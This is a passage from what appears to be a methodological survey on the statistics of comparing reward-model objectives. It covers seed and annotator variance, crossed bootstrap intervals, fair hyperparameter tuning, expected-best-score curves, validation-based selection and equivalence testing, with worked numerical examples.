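| Training seed | The initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples | Retrain with other seeds |
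| Training data | The prompts and responses that have labels | Retrain on different random subsets |
| Annotators | The people who give the labels | Have separate groups label the same responses, and train on each group's labels |

If the sources are independent, their variances add, and each one shrinks only with more samples from that source. Suppose the gap on RewardBench has a standard error of 0.37 points from the items and 0.40 from the seeds, with one run per objective, for a total of 0.54. Doubling the number of test items lowers the total to 0.48, while training each objective with three seeds lowers it to 0.44. Neither change measures how much the gap would vary with other training data or other annotators.

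Two recent papers reach different conclusions about the largest source of uncertainty because they repeated different steps. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds and calls the sampling of test items the dominant source. Its three runs used one finished model, with settings that make the answers almost deterministic. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained its model with new seeds and found that variation between seeds was roughly twice the usual sampling error. Only retraining shows how much a training method's results vary. Neither study used reward models, so their figures don't apply to them, but a paper that reports "three seeds" should state whether it repeated the training or only the evaluation.

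Scoring can also add noise. The Interconnects post on scores that change with batch size also describes a model that gave five copies of the same text in one batch scores from −1.98 to −2.74, which the post attributes to faulty batch processing in a software library. Scoring a few duplicate responses takes little compute and can catch such a fault before it affects a comparison.

### Seed variance in reward models

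Lin and colleagues list the accuracy of every hard-label model separately, so readers can compare the variation between seeds with the variation between objectives. Their three Bradley-Terry models, which differed only in their seeds, scored 74.32%, 74.88% and 74.55% on the same 22,561 pairs. The averages for Bradley-Terry, NormBT and BSR differ by only 0.06 points, about a tenth of that range. With one seed per objective, any of the three could have scored highest.

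The Bradley-Terry scores have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.40 points. Two runs of the same objective would then differ by 0.3 points or more about 45% of the time. Detecting a true 0.3-point gap with 80% power would take about 14 runs per objective, even with an unlimited test set. These figures are rough because three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation.

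Using the same seeds for every objective can reduce the number of runs needed. Seed 17 gave the highest accuracy for four of the five objectives, perhaps because it produced a favourable order of training examples. The gap between NormBT and Bradley-Terry has a standard deviation of 0.14 points when computed seed by seed, compared with 0.36 when the runs are treated as unrelated.

Reusing a seed number doesn't guarantee the same model. For another part of their study, Lin and colleagues trained a second set of Bradley-Terry models with the same seeds, batch size, learning rate and schedule as the main set. The model trained with seed 29 scored 74.90% in the second set and 74.55% in the main one. The scoring layers may have started from different weights, or small differences in the chip's arithmetic may have grown during training.

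Lin and colleagues used a crossed bootstrap to include both items and seeds in their confidence intervals. Each of its 50,000 draws resamples the prompts and, separately, the three seeds, and applies the same draw to every arm. Resampling prompts rather than pairs accounts for the similarity of pairs that share a prompt. But the method still relies on only three independent training runs, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. One draw in nine picks the same seed all three times, and resampling three values understates their variance by a third on average.

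### Reward models that agree on the test set

Changing the seed can affect a reward model far more on new responses than on the test set. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) using T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every size and task.

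The tasks were choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, choosing between a chatbot's replies, and judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models scored almost the same, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. Yet on the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, though less often than the 94% expected from random choices.

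Reward models that shared a pretraining run also shared errors. When one picked the best of several responses, others from the same run rated its choice more highly than models from other runs did. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less alike, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

When reward models trained with different objectives pick different responses, the objectives may not be the cause, because two runs of one objective can differ just as much. The experimenter first needs to measure how much runs of the same objective disagree. Repeating only the fine-tuning also understates how much the result could change with another base model. Few laboratories can afford to repeat pretraining, so the practical substitute is to run the comparison on several published base models, although those also differ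 in size, architecture and training data.

Training only the scoring layers takes less compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) partly trained a reward model on a 2-billion-parameter base, froze the base, and trained ten scoring layers on top of it, with 20,480 trainable parameters in all. It measured disagreement as the variance of the layers' raw scores on each response. This design leaves out variation in the base model. It can also overstate disagreement, because layers whose scores differ only by a constant add to the variance even though they rank responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid that problem by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

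### Learning rates and the number of trials

Training every objective at the same learning rate favours the objective that the rate was chosen for. Suppose that objectives A and B each reach 80% accuracy at their best learning rates, which are 2 millionths for A and 8 millionths for B, and that each loses two points at the other's best rate. An experimenter who tunes the rate for A and then uses it for B will measure 80% for A and 78% for B. A paper that proposes B might tune the rate for B instead, use it for both, and report a two-point gain.

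Sharing settings between base models creates the same risk. Malik and colleagues did most of their tuning on one 8-billion-parameter model, then applied the best settings to selected 70-billion-parameter models. This saves a lot of compute, but a poor result at 70 billion parameters could come from settings that suit only the smaller model.

Separate searches remove this bias only if they are equally thorough. The table gives the expected best of several independent scores from the same normal distribution, in standard deviations above the average:

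| Number of trials | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 |

If accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, an objective tuned with ten trials will beat an equally good one tuned with three by 0.7 points on average. Giving each objective the same number of trials isn't always enough to make the comparison fair. Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each objective, but trained with regression for two passes over the data and with Bradley-Terry for one.

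In other parts of machine learning, better-controlled tuning can remove reported gains. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, studied optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. Earlier work had reported that simpler optimisers gave better results than Adam, a popular one, but that advantage disappeared when Choi and colleagues tuned more settings than the learning rate. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested losses that teach a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best. This study is closer to reward modelling because it also compares losses.

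*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best validation score for each number of trials, instead of one score after an unstated amount of tuning. If $F(v)$ is the share of settings that score $v$ or less, the best of $k$ random trials scores $v$ or less with probability $F(v)^k$, so one large search is enough to estimate the expected best score for each $k$.

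Curves of expected best score against number of tuning trials can cross. Suppose objective A scores 78% with every setting, while B scores 82% with a fifth of its settings and 75% with the rest. The expected best score for B after $k$ trials is $82 - 7 \times 0.8^k$, which is 77.5% after two trials, 78.4% after three and 81.2% after ten. A is therefore the better choice with one or two trials, and B with three or more. If a paper reports only the best score after ten trials, B will look better even to readers who can run only one or two.

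The curve also helps when one objective has more settings to tune than the other, such as a margin or a penalty weight. An equal number of trials then covers less of the larger search space, and the curve shows whether that objective is still improving when the budget runs out. If each trial takes much more compute for one objective, plotting the scores against compute is more informative.

### Choosing settings on separate data

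A larger search can raise a score by finding a better setting or by finding one that happens to score well. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Reporting the highest of the ten scores overstates the true accuracy by 0.6 points on average, while reporting the highest of three overstates it by 0.3. Choosing the setting on validation data and testing it once on separate items removes this bias. A larger search is still more likely to find a better setting, so the objectives being compared need the same number of trials.

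*RewardUQ* (2026) used this procedure to compare four ways for a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. The researchers searched each method's settings separately, using about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. They discarded settings with poorly calibrated probabilities, ranked the rest by a fixed formula, and only then tested the top-ranked settings on RewardBench. No method was consistently ahead, and the model's size and starting weights mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, they fell behind the two methods that also train the language model. The choice of starting model can therefore decide such a comparison even if the tuning is fair.

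Selection can also happen after training. Aouad and colleagues chose the learning rate on 512 validation comparisons, from 64 prompts that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. But they chose N, the number of responses in best-of-N, by the highest gold reward on the same 128 prompts they used for the reported result. The bias is probably small, since neighbouring values of N give similar rewards and the researchers averaged over many subsets of responses. It could still favour the objective with the noisier curve when objectives are compared. Choosing N on half the prompts and reporting the reward on the other half would avoid this.

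### Testing whether two objectives are equivalent

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two objectives perform equally well, because a small or noisy experiment can miss real differences. A claim of equality needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between the negative and positive margins.

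In the RewardBench example, the gap is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.37, so the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9. The two models count as equivalent if the equivalence margin is one point, but not if it is half a point. Adding the assumed seed variation raises the standard error to 0.54, and the interval then runs from −0.6 to 1.2. With that wider interval, the result supports neither a difference between the objectives nor equivalence within one point.

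*Persuasion Index* (2026) compares two classifiers of persuasive text that were 53.3% and 51.6% accurate. McNemar's test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.434 and the equivalence test gave 0.095, so neither reached the 5% threshold. The test set was therefore too small to show whether the classifiers differed or were equivalent. A paper that reported only the first p-value could easily present this result as a tie.

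Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If two models are truly equal and disagree on 4% of items, about 3,400 items give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within one percentage point. A half-point margin requires four times as many.

The equivalence margin has to reflect the reward model's intended use. Lin and colleagues' one-point margin applied only to accuracy, so someone choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning should also set a margin for the policy's quality. An experimenter who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any two objectives look equivalent.

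Stating a minimum important difference also helps prevent studies with very large test sets from treating trivial differences as meaningful. In Zang and colleagues' framework, the test statistic is the average change in confidence, divided by the standard deviation of the changes and multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. With 2,985 pairs, an average change of only 0.036 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level. They therefore count a weakness only if it is both significant and larger than a tolerable amount, and they correct for testing ten kinds of change at once. A study that compares several objectives on many benchmark categories needs a similar correction, because with 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.
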